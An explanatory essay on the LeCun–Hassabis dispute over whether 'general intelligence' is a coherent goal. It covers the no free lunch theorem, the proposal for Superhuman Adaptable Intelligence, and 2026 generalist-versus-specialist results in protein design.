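In his December reply to Hassabis, LeCun said that their disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary", and much of it was. Hassabis had already accepted that any finite system specializes to some degree. On LeCun's side, Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Both men also expect human-level AI.

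The two sides still disagree about whether human ability is a fair standard for the word "general", which problems a learner should have to solve, and whether one broad system can match a collection of specialists.

### Whether "general" can mean "human-level"

LeCun objects to calling human-level ability "general". The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen took the opposite view in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think there is no sharp test for general intelligence, but that people can recognize clear cases without one. Humans are "paradigm examples", but a pocket calculator is not one, even though it does arithmetic better than any human.

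Chen and his co-authors concluded that AI systems were already generally intelligent. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sorted the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judged that leading language models met both. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve either, so they did not make it a condition of general intelligence.

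If clear examples fix the meaning of a word, LeCun's denial that humans are general looks like a mistake about what "general" means. Physicists found that a table is mostly empty space, but people went on calling tables solid because they had always used the word to distinguish tables from things like puddles. In the same way, people use "general" to distinguish a person from a calculator, no matter how few of the possible functions a person can compute.

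Chen and his co-authors set aside LeCun's view without arguing against it. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in a comment on Daily Nous, they call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent and interesting, but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". This is a strange reason to give six weeks after two of the best-known people in AI had argued about it in public.

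Easwaran also doubted that Turing would have shared their assumption. Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but it isn't obvious that he had one for intelligence. A universal machine usually runs more slowly than the machine it imitates. If acting intelligently includes acting in time, the universal machine could be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates.

Another reader, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the Nature comment. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet dismisses the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". Story replied that controlling a body is one of the cognitive abilities humans have, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still fail the definition. His objection helps LeCun, who thinks people underrate the skills needed to move around in the physical world.

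Goldfeder and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they were quibbling over a word, and replied that "when defining the end goal of an entire field, semantics are extremely important". They held that a goal should be achievable, measurable, and consistent with its name. They tested several definitions of AGI against these conditions and rejected them all, including an earlier one from Hassabis, "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They called it inconsistent with its name because it covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones. They also worried that people who believe humans are general will aim only to imitate humans.

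Hassabis's career is poor evidence that the goal of AGI has misled the field, though a badly chosen goal could. DeepMind pursued AGI from the start and still built AlphaFold, which does something no human can do unaided.

### Which problems count

Both sides cite the no free lunch theorem, which a small example can illustrate. The two nerve fibres from LeCun's counting argument have four patterns and 16 functions. A learner sees the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10, and has to guess the answer for 11. If all three answers are no, only two of the 16 functions fit, one that always answers no and one that answers yes only for 11. If every function is equally likely, the learner has a 50% chance of being right whatever it guesses.

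The other seven possible sets of three answers work the same way. Each leaves two possible functions, which give different answers for 11, so every fixed rule for guessing is right for exactly 8 of the 16 functions. A learner that guesses the most common answer so far does no better than one that guesses the opposite.

A learner can break the tie by favouring simple functions. Legg and Hutter halve the weight of an environment for every extra bit in its description, and a learner can weight functions the same way. Say that "always no" takes 2 bits to describe and "yes only for 11" takes 5. Their weights are then 1/4 and 1/32, so "always no" is eight times as likely, and a learner that guesses no will be right 8 times in 9. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data to others.

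The data can't supply this bias. If the answers for 00, 01 and 10 are no, yes and yes, the remaining candidates are "at least one fibre is on" and "exactly one fibre is on". Which is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. The choice of language matters less for large problems, because translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of a description.

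In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, used the theorem against general intelligence in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that if no method beats chance across all possible problems, intelligence only makes sense in relation to particular problems. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use that body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected the same year in "A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion" that the theorem concerns all possible problems, whereas the real world is highly structured.

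Yudkowsky was right about the theorem. If every function were equally likely, specialists would be useless too. AlphaFold would do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible relation between amino-acid sequences and shapes. The theorem shows that a learner needs some bias, but a bias towards simplicity could help with proteins, chess and laundry. Chollet's octopus example is harder to dismiss, because the human brain may not have the right bias for every kind of structure in the world. LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve raises the same difficulty.

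Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem, which they state as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem, to argue that no system could be good at "literally anything computable". The theorem rules out a learner that beats every specialist on every problem, but Hassabis had not claimed to have one. His position requires a learner that does well on the problems that actually arise in the world.

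Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson looked for such a bias in neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They found that language models are more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions, even before training, when their weights are random. Networks designed for one field, such as computer vision, could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. A network can only compress data by finding regularities in it, so this result suggests that its bias is broader than the purpose it was designed for.

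Wilson developed the idea in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He recommended flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions, which enough data can override, instead of hard limits on what a model can represent. A convolutional network's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels is one such limit, which a transformer does not have.

This work supports Hassabis on whether one bias can serve many fields, but not on how much data a learner needs. A learner with a weak preference for simplicity may need a billion examples to find the right answer, where one with a stronger, more specific assumption would need a hundred. Goldfeder and colleagues want models with strong assumptions about the world because they care about how fast a system learns.

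### The proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and also able to adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, since the list of possible skills is endless and nobody could finish testing it.

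Researchers at DeepMind also care about learning. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on DeepMind's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing. He added that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI.

SAI differs more clearly from Hassabis's goal in that it emphasizes specialists. The paper's slogan is that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. Its main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains with a design and training specific to protein structure.

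Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. But this argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of training, and 8 of those units go to learning something that all ten need. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, whereas one system that learns the common part once would need 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. They accept that shared structure can help, so the dispute is about how much structure real tasks share.

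Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, a model with a single adjustable number, w, might have an error of (w − 1)² on one task and (w + 1)² on another. Separate models would set w to 1 and −1 and make no errors. A shared model has the lowest total error at w = 0, where its error is 1 on each task. Giving the shared model two numbers and a switch that selects the right one for each task removes the conflict.

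Some large models use a more elaborate version of this switch, sending each input to a few specialized groups of weights. Goldfeder and colleagues count these models as evidence for specialization, and they concede that a broad system could match a protein specialist if it specialized internally. This concession considerably weakens their slogan, because they could then count a single AI that folds both proteins and laundry as a success for specialization.

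A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that humans can learn "anything not everything". Most people could have trained as a plumber or an accountant, but few do both jobs well. Similarly, engineers could train one copy of an architecture on proteins and another on laundry. They would then have two specialists, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, and good evidence for Hassabis's claim that the architecture is general.

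The definition of SAI doesn't settle which tasks outside the human domain count. Goldfeder and colleagues include only tasks with "utility", but leave others to decide what that means and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. The choice does affect their argument, because their measure depends on it. Suppose one system learns a protein task in 1 hour and a household task in 100, while another takes 20 hours for each. If the tasks are weighted equally, the second system is faster, averaging 20 hours against 50.5. If the protein task gets 90% of the weight, the first is faster, averaging 10.9 hours against 20. More generally, the no free lunch theorem implies that ranking learners requires deciding which problems matter.

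Human ability also remains part of the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reject measuring progress against human intelligence, but determining whether a system exceeds humans at every human task requires comparing it with humans. They avoid contradicting themselves because they don't call SAI general. Still, a system that could learn every human task and many others would be hard to distinguish from what Hassabis calls a general intelligence.

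### Generalists and specialists in 2026

In protein design, general-purpose models now compete with specialized ones, which makes it a good test of the slogan. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how its GPT-6 models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, as many drugs do. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing.

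Of 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports these figures and compares them with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported in 2023. OpenAI acknowledged the gap but noted that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen candidates and what they count as binding.

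GPT-6 did better when it started from existing antibodies. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound (70%). Its changes to fragments of five therapeutic antibodies preserved binding in 179 of 272 cases (66%).

On MotifBench, a computational test of designing a protein around a required structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialized model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general models can also follow instructions in ordinary language, such as how many helices to include, which RFdiffusion cannot do. Breadth is therefore an advantage in protein design, the specialized model's own field. But the general models still trail specialized ones at predicting complete protein structures, the task the slogan mentions.

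*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a different arrangement. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models chose where on each target a protein should attach, then ran publicly available specialist models to produce and screen the designs. They found proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs bound, depending on the model and the setup, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. The GPT-6.2 experiments used different targets and screening, so these rates don't show that Claude is better at designing proteins.

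The arrangement fits Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendation to combine specialists where necessary. But they expected engineers to design the coordination, and Claude did it with almost no human help. That takes the kind of broad competence they consider a poor goal.

In one of Anthropic's results, the success rate of its Mythos Preview model rose from 26.7% to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. This seems to favour focus, but either of two other differences could explain some of the improvement. The single-target sessions had up to 2,500 hours of computing on specialized chips per target, whereas the combined session had fewer than 1,000, and the two setups did not cover exactly the same targets. In any case, the model was equally general in both setups.

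Doing laundry is a harder test for general-purpose models than working with proteins. In a reply to Wilson in July 2026, LeCun said again that robots lack the abilities of a cat. If he is right, today's AI is less broad than its performance in mathematics and biology suggests, and Moravec's paradox still holds. But this does not show that specialized systems would do better, because his point applies to specialized robots too.

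A fair comparison would give a specialist and a generalist the same total budget. Researchers could train one model only on proteins and another on proteins, text, code and videos of housework, then compare their predictions for proteins that neither had seen. If the protein model stayed ahead as budgets grew, even against broad models with specialized internal parts, that would support Goldfeder and colleagues. If the broad model caught up or won, that would suggest that models gain more from what the tasks have in common than from specializing.

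The researchers could also count how many examples each model needs to learn an unfamiliar task, which is the measure Goldfeder and colleagues propose. Neither protein experiment measured this. Hassabis's side would gain the most support if a single trained system that already designed proteins learned to fold laundry from a few demonstrations. LeCun's would gain the most if robots with specialized world models learned housework quickly and general-purpose models did not, even with far more computation.
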